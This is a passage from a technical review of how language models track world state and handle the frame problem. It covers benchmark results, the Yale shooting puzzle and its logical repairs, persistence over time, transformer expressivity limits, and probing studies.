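The explanation also fits badly with the results of a Llama-3.1-8B model that Handa and colleagues fine-tuned on the benchmark's training questions. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on static properties rose from 89% after one action to 97% after 19. Fine-tuning does not shorten the test prompts, so their length alone can't prevent a model from getting these facts right. The model may have learned that connections never change and that it can answer from the starting description, but the other models could have used the same method. Handa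 and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by adding irrelevant text while keeping the number of actions fixed.

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on puzzles about people who change positions and found that accuracy did not drop when the puzzles included more people. One possible reason is that a random question about a larger group is more likely to concern two people whose relative position never changed, so a model can answer it from the starting arrangement. A correct answer about an unaffected fact therefore does not show that the model followed the actions.

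Facts that are false also stay false unless an action changes them. If truck 2 is not at B, it is still not at B after truck 1 loads a parcel at A. Descriptions mostly list what is true, so a model often has to infer that a fact is false because it isn't mentioned. In the discussion of their results, Handa and colleagues report that accuracy was 12.16 points lower on questions about false facts than on questions about true ones. However, their introduction gives the same number as the gap between questions that mix true and false facts and questions about only one kind.

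The published scores support the first version. Averaged over the three models without fine-tuning and the three sequence lengths, scores for true and false facts differ by 12.4 points, while scores for mixed questions are only about 3 points below the average of the other two kinds. The gap between true and false facts is 11 points after one action, 18 after ten and 8 after 19. Because the gap is present after one action and does not grow steadily, the models probably have more trouble with negation itself than with keeping false facts false over time.

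### One action per call

Wu and Liu designed ProRAC to make long sequences easier by having a model rewrite the full state after each action. The model first extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question. It then uses a separate call for each action and checks the action's preconditions before applying it. After the last action, it compares the final state with the question.

Wu and Liu tested this on true/false questions from ActionReasoningBench, after correcting wrong labels. On questions about the whole state, GPT-4o's average over six domains rose from 75% with a plain prompt to 89% with ProRAC, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 75% to 86%. Taking a majority vote over five answers raised GPT-4o's average only to 80%. GPT-4o-mini's average rose only from 68% to 70% with ProRAC, and its score in the Depots domain fell from 82% to 66%. Making one call per action only helps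 a model that handles single steps reliably, because each call starts from the previous call's output, including any mistakes.

In Visitall, the seventh domain, all three models did worse on these questions with ProRAC than with a plain prompt. GPT-4o fell from 80% to 53%, probably from 12 correct answers out of 15 to 8. But its accuracy on applicability questions in the same domain rose from 69% to 95%. Wu and Liu suspect the problem is the long list of connections between squares. A five-by-five grid has 40 pairs of neighbouring squares, or 80 facts if the description lists each connection in both directions. The model has to write them all out again to record that the robot moved one square. One remedy would be to move the connections from the state into the domain description, as a programmer would do with constants, but Wu and Liu do not report trying this.

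Wu and Liu use the term "frame problem" both for changing unrelated objects and for failing to change related objects that should have changed. They give no counts, so it is unclear which error is more common or whether rewriting the full state affects their relative frequency. They also found errors that occurred before any action. In Depots, for example, a model correctly recorded that a crate was on a pallet but omitted the fact that the pallet was therefore not clear. ProRAC then carries such a mistake through the whole sequence of actions.

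### From one step to nineteen

If a model gets each step completely right with probability p, and steps fail independently, it gets a whole projection of n steps right with probability pⁿ. For 19 actions, 99% accuracy per step leaves about 83% of projections fully correct, and 98% leaves about 68%. Even 99% per step is hard to reach, since a step with 50 independent facts requires 99.98% accuracy on each fact. Wang and colleagues applied the same calculation to GPT-4's best score on changing transitions, 59.9%, and concluded that accuracy would fall below 1% after ten steps.

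A model's errors on the facts within a single answer can be roughly independent. If they were fully independent, ChatGPT's 92% accuracy per fact in the box game would make 0.92²⁰, or 19%, of whole states correct, and Yang and Ettinger observed 22%. With five worked examples, accuracy was 95% per fact, which would make 36% of whole states correct, and they observed 36%. In their other settings with normal instructions, the observed share was up to 11 percentage points higher than independence would give, but each setting had only 50 test cases.

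The assumption that errors are independent between steps is harder to defend. GPT-4o's accuracy on Handa and colleagues' open questions about the whole state was 73% after one action, 74% after ten and 76% after 19. If each action had added a separate 27% risk of error, accuracy after 19 would have been below 1%. Most of the mistakes must therefore have come from something the model did once per question, such as reading the description or listing the facts. Treating accuracy on single actions as per-step accuracy, and raising it to the power of the number of steps, can greatly underestimate accuracy on longer sequences.

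Li and colleagues' results show the same problem. Their trained Qwen model predicted the exact response in TextWorld, a text adventure environment, only 71% of the time. At that rate, it would get ten responses in a row exactly right about 3% of the time. But when agents played inside the model and their actions were replayed in the real game, they succeeded 92% as often as when they played the real game directly. Many of the model's inexact responses must have differed from the real ones in wording, not in what mattered for the game.

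The formula is also too pessimistic when some problems are harder than others. If a model makes no mistakes on 90% of problems and gets each step right 90% of the time on the rest, its average is 99% per step, but about 91% of its 19-step projections are fully correct, not the 83% the formula gives. Errors can also cancel out. If a model wrongly moves truck 2 to B and the next action drives truck 2 to B, the final state is correct. Yang and Ettinger found that some of ChatGPT's invented changes produced correct answers by accident in this way.

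The formula is too optimistic if the error rate rises as the sequence gets longer. Chen and colleagues measured how accuracy changes as models predict further ahead. Without feedback, the average score fell from 0.68 for the nearest part of the future to 0.44 for the farthest when the rules were spelled out, and from 0.27 to 0.04 when they were described only in general terms. When the simulator returned the true result after every action, the score under the less detailed rules fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. This suggests that the models' own earlier errors caused much of the decline, although feedback also let them work out missing details of the rules. Errors that lead to more errors do not change the 83% figure, because a projection with one mistake has already failed, but they can make a failed projection wrong about more and more facts instead of just one.

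### Losing track before acting wrongly

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, argue that agents lose track of the world abruptly, at a threshold, rather than through a gradual build-up of errors. They tested agents on three simulated tasks: moving objects between rooms and containers, getting through a building with keys and switches, and running software tools that depend on each other's outputs. They varied the number of things to track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and the number of conditions linking actions to the current state (1, 2, 4 or 6), and did 100 runs of up to 40 steps for each of the 16 combinations. The agent kept a written record of the state. One model call chose an action, and another updated the record by adding new facts and removing outdated ones.

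In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with 5 things to track and never with 20 or 40. A constant rate of independent errors can't explain such a steep drop. If the true success rate with 5 things were 99%, and 20 things gave four times as many chances for error, the agent would still succeed 96% of the time, or 85% with sixteen times as many chances. The risk of error per fact must therefore have risen with the number of facts to track, unless the agent failed the larger puzzles for another reason, such as running out of steps. Song and Cai did find that task length had a separate, significant effect.

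They also compared the agent's record with the true state at every step, and counted the record as failed once its average agreement over recent steps fell below 50%. They looked at runs that collapsed near the point where success dropped. Across the three tasks and two models (Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini), the record failed before the first impossible action in 71% to 78% of these runs and at the same step in most of the others. The median lead was two steps. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in the object-moving task, agreement with the true state was 84% three steps before the first impossible action and 39% at the step where it happened.

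This is good evidence that these agents usually had a badly wrong picture of the world before they tried something impossible. It is weaker evidence that state tracking fails before planning does, because Song and Cai timed only impossible actions, and an agent can also plan badly by choosing a possible action. Their agreement score also combines dropped, altered and outdated facts, so it does not show whether the agents kept too little of the old state or too much.

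Song and Cai's estimates do not clearly support their conclusion that stronger models can handle a larger load before they collapse. The critical number of things to track was about 19 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for GPT-4o, 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 for Llama-3 70B, so GPT-4o-mini did better than the larger GPT-4o. All four models were small or old by the time the paper came out, and the thresholds may be quite different for current models.

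## The Yale shooting puzzle and how long facts last

Persistence is a strict rule in the planning domains behind these benchmarks, but only a default in everyday reasoning. By the mid-1980s many researchers expected non-monotonic logics to capture that default. Hanks and McDermott (1986) tested this in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* with a short story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person who was alive at the start. Readers conclude that the person dies, but the logics could not derive this. Later papers usually cite the revised journal version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), and call the story the Yale shooting problem, after the university where Hanks and McDermott worked.

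### Two histories with one abnormality each

Hanks and McDermott wrote the story as four axioms:

1. The victim is alive in the starting situation, S0.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting with a loaded gun makes the victim dead, and is abnormal with respect to the victim's being alive.
4. A fact that is true before an event is still true after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

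The fourth axiom is the persistence default. Let T(f, s) mean that fact f is true in situation s, and AB(f, e, s) that event e is abnormal with respect to f in s. The axiom is then

T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, result(e, s)).

Loading the gun leads from S0 to S1, waiting leads to S2 and shooting leads to S3.

These axioms leave open which other events are abnormal. John McCarthy had proposed a method called circumscription, which assumes no more abnormalities than the axioms require. A complete history that satisfies the axioms is minimal if no other such history's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. A conclusion follows only if it is true in every minimal history.

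Working forwards from S0 gives the expected history. Nothing requires loading to be abnormal with respect to the victim's life, so the victim is alive in S1, and by axiom 2 the gun is loaded. Nothing requires waiting to be abnormal either, so the victim is still alive and the gun is still loaded in S2. By axiom 3 the shot then kills the victim, which is the only abnormality.

Working backwards from the shot gives a different history. Suppose the shot is normal and the victim stays alive. By axiom 3 the gun cannot have been loaded in S2, because shooting with a loaded gun is always abnormal. But the gun was loaded in S1, so by axiom 4 the wait must have been abnormal with respect to its being loaded. The only abnormality in this history is that the gun became unloaded during the wait.

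Every history needs at least one abnormality, and these two have exactly one each. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both histories are minimal, and comparing the number of abnormalities would not favor either one. All that follows about S3 is that the victim is either alive or dead. This happens because the method treats all changes alike. It counts the death as an abnormality even though axiom 3 explains it, and gives the same weight to the unloading, which nothing explains.

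Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in the other leading non-monotonic logics. This was a surprise, because competing outcomes normally come from two defaults that contradict each other. If Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, a logic has no basis for deciding whether Richard Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. The shooting story has only one default, but applying it to the gun conflicts with applying it to the victim.

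### Ruling out the gun that unloads itself

The most direct repair uses the order of events. The expected history has no abnormality until the shot, whereas the other has one during the wait. Hanks and McDermott therefore suggested preferring histories in which abnormalities come as late as possible. They credited the idea to Yoav Shoham but thought that the published logics could not express it. Kautz's *The Logic of Persistence* expressed it in a modified form of circumscription, which compares two histories at the earliest moment their changes differ and selects the one with fewer changes at that moment. The gun's unloading is the earliest difference, so this method selects the history without it.

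Hanks and McDermott replied that repairs of this kind require someone to work out first which conclusions are reasonable and then find an axiom that produces them. The conclusions therefore come from the preference for late changes. The circumscription axioms, they wrote, usually end up as "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory".

Other researchers put causation into the axioms. A fact then changes only if some event causes the change, and waiting causes nothing. Successor state axioms give the same result, because they list the actions that can unload a gun and waiting is not among them. Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, point out a difficulty for the causal approach when facts depend on each other. If "dead" is a separate fluent, defined as "not alive", then assuming as few causal connections as possible does not guarantee that shooting causes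 death, and it also permits a reading in which *loading* the gun kills the victim.

Their own solution makes abnormality depend only on the current state, not on how it came about. It also requires every consistent state to exist, whether or not the story reaches it. Shooting when the victim is alive and the gun is loaded is therefore abnormal in every history, including the one in which the gun unloads itself. That history has a second abnormality, the wait. The expected history has only the unavoidable one, so it is the only history left.

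### Inferring an unexplained change

All these methods predict forwards, from a known start to an unknown end. In Baker and Ginsberg's murder mystery, which resembles an example of Kautz's, the reasoner already knows the end. Fred is alive, someone fires a gun at him and then waits, and at the end Fred is dead. We aren't told whether the gun was loaded, but the natural conclusion is that it was. A preference for late changes gives the wrong answer, because it has Fred die during the wait. A preference for early changes has him die at the shot, but it doesn't establish that the gun was loaded, since he might have died for no reason just as someone fired an empty gun. The causal approaches and Baker and Ginsberg's own method both give the right answer.

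The mystery is easy to solve if the reasoner has a fixed and complete account of what each action does. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) defines postdiction as finding every earlier state from which an action could have led to what one now believes. Waiting changes nothing, so Fred was already dead when the wait began. This means that before the shot, either Fred was dead or the gun was loaded. Fred was alive at that point, so the gun was loaded.

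In Kautz's missing-car example, no listed action explains the change. Someone parks a car in the morning and later finds it gone. A preference for late changes implies that the car disappeared just before the owner looked, although a thief could equally have taken it five minutes after it was parked. Kautz concluded that his method, which orders changes only by time, works when that order matches the order of causes, and that a full solution needs a richer theory of causation. Plain circumscription fails on the Yale shooting puzzle but handles the missing car better. It counts one abnormality whenever the car disappears, so it favours no particular time and correctly leaves the question open.

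Preferring late changes also leads to errors in forward prediction. Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, works through about a dozen test stories collected by Erik Sandewall. In one, a gunman loads a gun and shoots at a turkey that may or may not be deaf. If the turkey can hear, it hides when it hears the gun being loaded, and the shot misses. The right conclusion is that the turkey is either deaf and dead or hearing and alive. Preferring late changes rules out the hiding, because it happens before the shot, and so wrongly implies that the turkey was deaf.

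Schubert solves most of the stories in ordinary logic by adding premises about what could explain each change and which relevant actions took place. The second kind of premise has to come from the storyteller. Suppose the story also contains the sentence "Between loading and firing, another action either did or did not take place". This is true whatever happened, so it adds no logical information, but readers can no longer assume that the gun is still loaded. According to Schubert, this is because readers expect a narrator to mention everything relevant, so they draw conclusions from what a story leaves out. A formal translation of the sentences alone does not capture these conclusions.

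### Familiar puzzles and language models

Language models might pick up such conventions from the stories they are trained on, but predicting the victim's death in the original wording is very weak evidence that a model has done so. The puzzle and its intended answer may have been in the training data, or the model may have learned only that people who are shot in stories tend to die. A model trained on the academic debate could also answer that the outcome is undetermined, which would be a poor answer to a plain question about a loaded gun.

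No published study seems to test language models on the Yale shooting puzzle with controlled variations. The nearest evidence comes from other well-known puzzles. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tests models on 97 puzzles that are common on the internet and on rewritten versions that look similar but have obvious answers. Every model did much better on the originals. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the same pattern for 11 models. The best were almost perfect on familiar puzzles but much worse after small changes, often because they gave the remembered solution when it no longer applied. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way helped but did not close the gap.

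*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) includes an example that is close to the frame problem, because the right answer is that nothing changes. In the original puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds and the number of rabbits follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the pair is permanently infertile. A model without reasoning training correctly answered that the number of rabbits stays the same. A reasoning-trained model called that reading trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and answered with the Fibonacci sequence.

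Newer models still have this weakness, to varying degrees. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models answered real riddles and imitations, which sounded like riddles but needed a literal answer. The models looked for a trick in 82.7% of the real riddles and 49.7% of the imitations. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to literal reasoning on most of the imitations, but each of the other eight looked for a trick in more than a third of them. A model might therefore be more likely to invent a way for the victim to survive when a shooting story is written like a logic puzzle than when it is told as an ordinary event.

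A useful test would change one detail of the Yale puzzle at a time, so that a model repeating a memorised answer would get some versions wrong.

| Version of the story | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Someone loads a gun, waits a minute and shoots | The victim dies |
| Someone fills a watering can, waits a minute and empties it over a laptop | The laptop gets soaked |
| Someone unloads the gun during the wait | The victim survives |
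| Someone spins the chamber of a partly loaded revolver during the wait | Unknown |
| During the wait, the gun is with a friend who may have unloaded it | Unknown |
| The wait lasts twenty years | Much less certain |

In one of Sandewall's variants of the puzzle, someone spins the gun's chamber. The test should also include a question about whether the gun is still loaded just before the shot. A model that predicts the death but cannot answer this question has probably not kept track of whether the gun stayed loaded during the wait.

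As a control, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* used two language models to move 64 of the trivial puzzles to new settings while keeping their logical structure and answers. When a story tests persistence, keeping the structure may not be enough to keep the answer. Schubert takes a story about a motorcycle that either catches a ferry or stays at the landing, and retells it step for step about a hungry man who either gets a table at a restaurant or waits in the foyer. It is reasonable to conclude that the motorcycle is now either across the water or still at the landing. That kind of conclusion is less safe for the man, who may have given up and gone home, or may be at a table still waiting for food. People expect different things to last in the two situations, so researchers should check the intended answers with human readers before using a new story to test a model.

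### The frame-problem benchmark of June 2025

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tests language models on the frame problem by name, but it uses the philosophers' version, which is about deciding what is relevant. In the test, 13 models each act as a city guide for a visitor who wants to go to the library. Each model gets a list of ten facts, including that a car has broken down in the street, a shopping centre is giving away ice cream, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, and trains are running late. The model has to say which facts affect the route, which it can ignore, and what route it suggests. It then has to revise the route because of construction work and a closed path near the café, and because the visitor now also wants to take a train to a museum.

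Each model answered five times, with no worked examples. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 10 on six criteria: relevance, the model of the situation, logic, adaptability, route optimisation and clarity. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The open models were much smaller, with under four billion parameters, and none averaged more than 28. Oka concludes that some closed models are beginning to give substantial answers to the problem.

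The scores only weakly support that conclusion. The prompt has no map and does not place the library relative to anything else, so nobody can tell whether a route passes the unstable building or is better than another. The "new" information was in the same prompt as the first question, so the models could see it before they answered anything. GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models tested, although it didn't see the models' names and rated o3 above itself. Oka acknowledges that the study relied on a single automated judge and that human raters still need to check the scores.

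The results also give a hint of how noisy the judge was. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, produced the same text five times and scored 28 each time, so its five trials are effectively one. A compressed version of Phi-3 scored 19, although Oka describes the content of its answers as superficially identical to the original's. If that description is right, wording alone changed the score by nine points, more than the gap between o3 and GPT-4o.

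The late trains are the best part of the design. They don't obviously affect a trip to the library, but they matter once the visitor wants to take a train. A test could check objectively whether a model ignores the delay in the first answer and uses it in the second. Oka's scoring includes this only in the general marks for relevance and adaptability.

### A parked car after an hour and after a month

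A solution that correctly keeps the gun loaded in the shooting puzzle would give the wrong answer if the wait were long enough. Hanks and McDermott remark that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded, but their rule keeps it loaded forever. Facts can also change during a short wait. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* objects to McCarthy and Hayes's telephone example because, in real life, the other person may well go out while the caller is looking up the number.

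One answer is to replace the default with a probability. In *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, Dean and Kanazawa (1989) developed a way to calculate how likely it is that a fact that was once true still holds later. Suppose there is a 1% chance each hour that someone moves a parked car. The probability that it is still there is 99% after an hour, 79% after a day and less than 0.1% after a month. A constant rate is unrealistic for an office car park, which empties in the evening and fills again the next morning. A car seen there during the day is more likely to be in its usual place 24 hours later than 12 hours later.

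OSCAR, a reasoning program by the philosopher John Pollock, keeps the default but weakens it over time. In the version that *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* describes, the strength of the inference that a fact still holds after time t is

2dᵗ − 1,

where d is a constant slightly below 1. If d is 0.99 per day, the strength is 0.98 after one day, 0.48 after 30 days and zero after about 69, when the old observation is no longer any reason to believe the fact. OSCAR also handles the shooting story, through a rule that causal knowledge overrides persistence. The shot gives it a reason to stop assuming that the victim is alive, while nothing gives it a reason to stop assuming that the gun is loaded. But one constant sets the rate of decay for everything, so a parked car and the building beside it become doubtful equally fast.

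Language models are trained on a great deal of text about cars and buildings, so they could estimate a different rate for each, but whether they do is largely untested. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023) tested related skills: common sense about events, putting events in order and giving consistent answers about time. GPT-4 did worse than people and some small specialised models, and larger models or more examples did not reliably help. Those results are three years old, and they don't show how long a model would treat an observation as current. Researchers could measure this by describing the same observation with different amounts of elapsed time, asking the model for the probability that it still holds, and comparing the answers with how often such facts last that long.

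An agent has to decide when to re-check what it observed earlier. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues classify looking as an epistemic action, which changes the agent's beliefs but not the world. No published experiment seems to measure whether language-model agents re-check old observations more often as time passes. A suitable test would let the world change while the agent was working on something else, state the time in the agent's input, and impose a small penalty for each check. It would also need to mix facts that change quickly, such as the stock of a popular item, with facts that rarely change, such as the warehouse's address. Otherwise it could not distinguish an agent that re-checks everything from one that re-checks only the facts likely to be out of date.

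## How a model carries a state forward

A planning program keeps track of a parked truck by copying its location into the next state. A language model that gives the right location may instead update a record of the world as it reads each action, or it may work out the location from the text only when asked. These two methods would lead to errors about different facts that the actions left unchanged, and researchers can partly tell the methods apart by looking inside the model.

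### Layers, attention and written steps

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a fixed number of layers, often a few dozen. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a further calculation transforms the result. After the last layer, the vector determines how likely each possible next token is. Later text cannot affect the vectors of earlier tokens, so the model processes "truck 1 drives to B" without using the question that comes after it.

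A model has the same number of layers however many actions a plan contains. If it simulated the plan inside its layers, one action per layer, a lower layer would have to compute the state after the second action before a higher layer could compute the state after the third. A model with 30 layers would therefore run out of layers after about 30 actions.

Written reasoning gets around this. Once the model has written "truck 1 is now at B", those words are part of the input for every later token, so the model can begin working out the next action's effects at the first layer with the new state available. The text serves as working memory, and the model makes another pass through all its layers for each token it writes.

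### Shuffling five objects

In the standard hard case for a transformer, five objects in a line are rearranged many times, and the model has to give their final order. Each rearrangement is a permutation, and composing all of them gives the answer. An instruction to swap positions 2 and 4 specifies only positions, so which objects move depends on every rearrangement before it.

Complexity theory makes the difficulty precise with two classes of problems. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. For NC¹, the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as composing permutations of five objects. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that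 answer without written steps inside TC⁰. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as researchers commonly assume, no such transformer can track sequences of these permutations at every length.

This limit applies only if the number of layers stays fixed as the sequence grows, the numbers in the vectors have limited precision, and the model must answer at once. It also concerns sequences of unbounded length, so a particular model could still get every shuffle of up to 100 steps right. Many tasks with a finite set of states are easier. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports that a fixed number of layers is enough for all "solvable" tasks of this kind, and that a number growing with the logarithm of the length is enough for every such task, solvable or not. Shuffling three objects is solvable because two simple running counts determine the final order. This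 kind of shortcut first fails with five objects.

A transformer can also handle the hard cases if it writes out enough steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can track any system with a fixed, finite set of states if the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length, the transformer gains little. In the usual proofs, the model writes down the current state after each action and reads it back before the next. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

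### Planning domains are mostly easier

An action in an ordinary planning domain usually specifies what it changes. "Drive truck 1 from A to B" includes the truck, its old location and its new one. If the plan is executable, truck 1 ends up at the destination of its last drive, so a model can look for that action without working out the states in between. Núñez-Molina and colleagues showed in 2025 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can in principle verify plain STRIPS plans over a fixed set of objects. The limit on shuffles is therefore a poor explanation for models' errors in Blocksworld or Logistics.

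A model may still fail to learn a method that it could in principle carry out. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, asked when a transformer that has trained on short plans can verify longer ones. They proved that it can do so in "well-formed" domains, where every effect of an action changes something whenever the action happens. For example, nobody can load a parcel that is already on the truck. In such a domain, actions that make a fact true alternate with actions that make it false, so its current value (1 for true, 0 for false) is

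starting value + number of actions that made it true − number of actions that made it false.

If truck 1 starts at A, leaves, returns and leaves again, the value of "truck 1 is at A" is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is 1 for the start, plus 1 for the return, minus 2 for the departures. A fact that no action changes keeps its starting value, so carrying it forward takes no extra computation. Attention is well suited to this kind of counting.

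Counting fails if actions can be redundant. Suppose a bag starts empty, people can add a red ball even when the bag already has one, and removing red takes out all the red balls. After three additions and one removal, subtracting removals from additions gives 2, but the bag contains red only if the last action was an addition. Effects that depend on the current state also cause difficulty. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours to the opposite setting, so a model has to work out whether each light was switched an odd or even number of times. Transformers can represent solutions to both problems, but they tend not to learn ones that keep working on longer sequences.

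Sarrof and colleagues trained small transformers on plans with 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans with up to 200. The models stayed accurate in the well-formed domains, became less accurate on longer plans when additions could be redundant, and did no better than chance on Lights Out. The researchers then rewrote Lights Out with a separate action for every combination of settings, so that each action's definition specified exactly what it changed, and the models generalised perfectly. They report that for 70% of the domains in a 2023 planning competition track, the standard problem generators produce only well-formed problems. The transformers learned a single task from scratch, so the experiments do not show how a large pretrained model checks a plan.

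### What a probe can recover

To find out whether a model's vectors contain a fact, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the fact from the vectors. They run the model on many texts, record its vectors, and train the probe on them without changing the model. A linear probe just computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and compares it with a threshold, so it can succeed only if the information is there in a simple form.

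Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, on plans from Blocksworld and a simplified Logistics domain. The training plans included the goal, the starting state and the actions, but not the states in between. The models solved 99% of new problems of the same size. Emami and colleagues then stopped each plan at a random step and trained one linear probe per fluent on the vectors at the tokens of the next action. The probes predicted almost perfectly whether the hand was empty, but did poorly on which block was on which. In Logistics, they did worst on the locations of packages.

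Emami and colleagues suggest that the number of examples may explain the difference, since the hand is empty about half the time while one particular block is rarely on another particular block. Tracking the hand also requires less memory. In Blocksworld, the hand is always empty after it puts down or stacks a block and always full after it picks up or unstacks one, so the model needs only the latest action to tell whether the hand is empty. Which block is on which may depend on an action many steps back, or on the starting state. The good result for the hand is therefore not evidence that the model carries facts forward.

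Probes could also predict almost perfectly whether the next action was possible, but the models' own probabilities often did not reflect this. Blocksworld models trained on efficient plans from a planning program ranked every possible next action above every impossible one in only 9% of test plans, compared with 80% for models trained on random sequences of possible actions. Training on efficient plans rewards a model for choosing the useful next action, but not for giving a high probability to actions that are possible but pointless. The model may therefore contain information about which actions are possible without using it to rank them. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the information they decoded affected the models' plans.

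A powerful probe can do the tracking itself. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used stories in which people walk between rooms and pick up or drop objects. A decoder used vectors from Qwen2.5-7B to predict where every object was after each sentence, with 98.1% accuracy. The decoder could carry values from one sentence to the next, and it had a built-in rule that an object is wherever the person holding it is. Its accuracy was 98.5% when Liu gave it only the input vectors for the current sentence's words, before any layer of the language model had processed them, so the decoder could be doing all the carrying of information between sentences. A version that kept the rule about held objects but judged people's locations and who held what separately for each sentence reached only 46.2% with the language model's vectors.

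Interventions give better evidence that a model uses a piece of information. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, then copy some of the vectors from one run into the other. If the output changes, those vectors affect the answer.

### Updating as it reads or answering when asked

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used both methods on small transformers they had trained to follow shuffles of three and five objects. The results fitted a method that combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then into groups of four, then eight, so that a sequence of 100 needs only seven rounds. They found no sign that the models worked through the rearrangements one at a time. Some models also used a shortcut, first working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible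 orders. These models generally did worse on longer sequences. Accuracy was almost perfect up to about the length of the training sequences and then fell steeply. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

In ordinary language, models seem instead to collect what they need about one thing once the text has named it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of seven boxes and a series of operations that put objects in, took them out or moved them. The text ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model had to complete. At that last word, linear probes on CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 model, identified whether an object was in the named box with nearly 90% accuracy. Probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30%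 accuracy, with chance at about 12%. If the model had worked through the operations in order, earlier states of the box would have appeared in lower layers, but they did not. Linear probes could miss a full state stored in a more complicated form, but Tang and colleagues also tried other positions in the text and got no better results.

Models may also work this way when they reason in writing. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* describes models that picked out the updates about one person and worked through them out of order. The models did better when people moved by a given number of places than when two people swapped. One person's moves can be added up without tracking anyone else, but the effect of a swap depends on where the other person is.

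These accounts lead to different predictions about unaffected facts. If a model updated a full state after every action, copying errors could build up, as they can when a model rewrites the state in text, and the same errors would appear in later answers about the same moment. A model that combines rearrangements in groups also has to carry the unmoved objects through every combination, so it should fail on both moved and unmoved objects in sequences longer than those it was trained on. A model that gathers facts when asked can take an unaffected fact straight from the starting description, however many actions follow. It should go wrong mainly when an irrelevant action mentions the same thing, and it could give inconsistent answers to two questions about the same state. GPT-4o's steady accuracy between one and 19 actions in the tests by Handa and colleagues fits this last account best, although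 nobody outside OpenAI can examine its vectors to check.

Tang and colleagues found a mechanism that produces such errors. When an object left a box, the model marked the object's name as removed, and the mark that affected the answer was the same whatever the box. This works if every object is unique, as in the original test. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three new situations and tested each with 300 texts.

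| Situation | CodeLlama-13B wrongly drops the object | Llama-3.1-70B wrongly drops the object |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from box 0, but the only hat is in box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from box 1 and then puts it in box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The two-pill example is purely a failure of persistence, because nothing happened to the pill in box 3. In the hat example, the action is impossible, so one could argue about what should follow. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark from the model's vectors, the missing pill reappeared in the model's answer in about three quarters of the failures. Both models are old, and they answered without written reasoning. The larger one made fewer of these errors.

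### Locked files and swapped reasoning

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studies what written reasoning adds when a model has to act. A model manages three log files and a report, each of which is locked or unlocked. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked one. The first message lists the locks. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background process switches the lock on a random file and names the file, but doesn't state whether it is now locked. The whole history stays in the prompt, so the model can always work out which files are locked.

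Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B targeted a locked file in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. When it reasoned before each command, this fell to about 2%, even if the prompt no longer contained its earlier reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, the share fell from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%. Keeping the earlier reasoning in the prompt made little further difference in eight-turn episodes, but in sixteen-turn episodes it reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

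Old notes can also mislead a model, because the facts they record may have changed. Mouseli and Moayedi chose 75 cases in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then had the background process lock it. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 31 cases when it could see its earlier notes and in 10 when it could not. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases.

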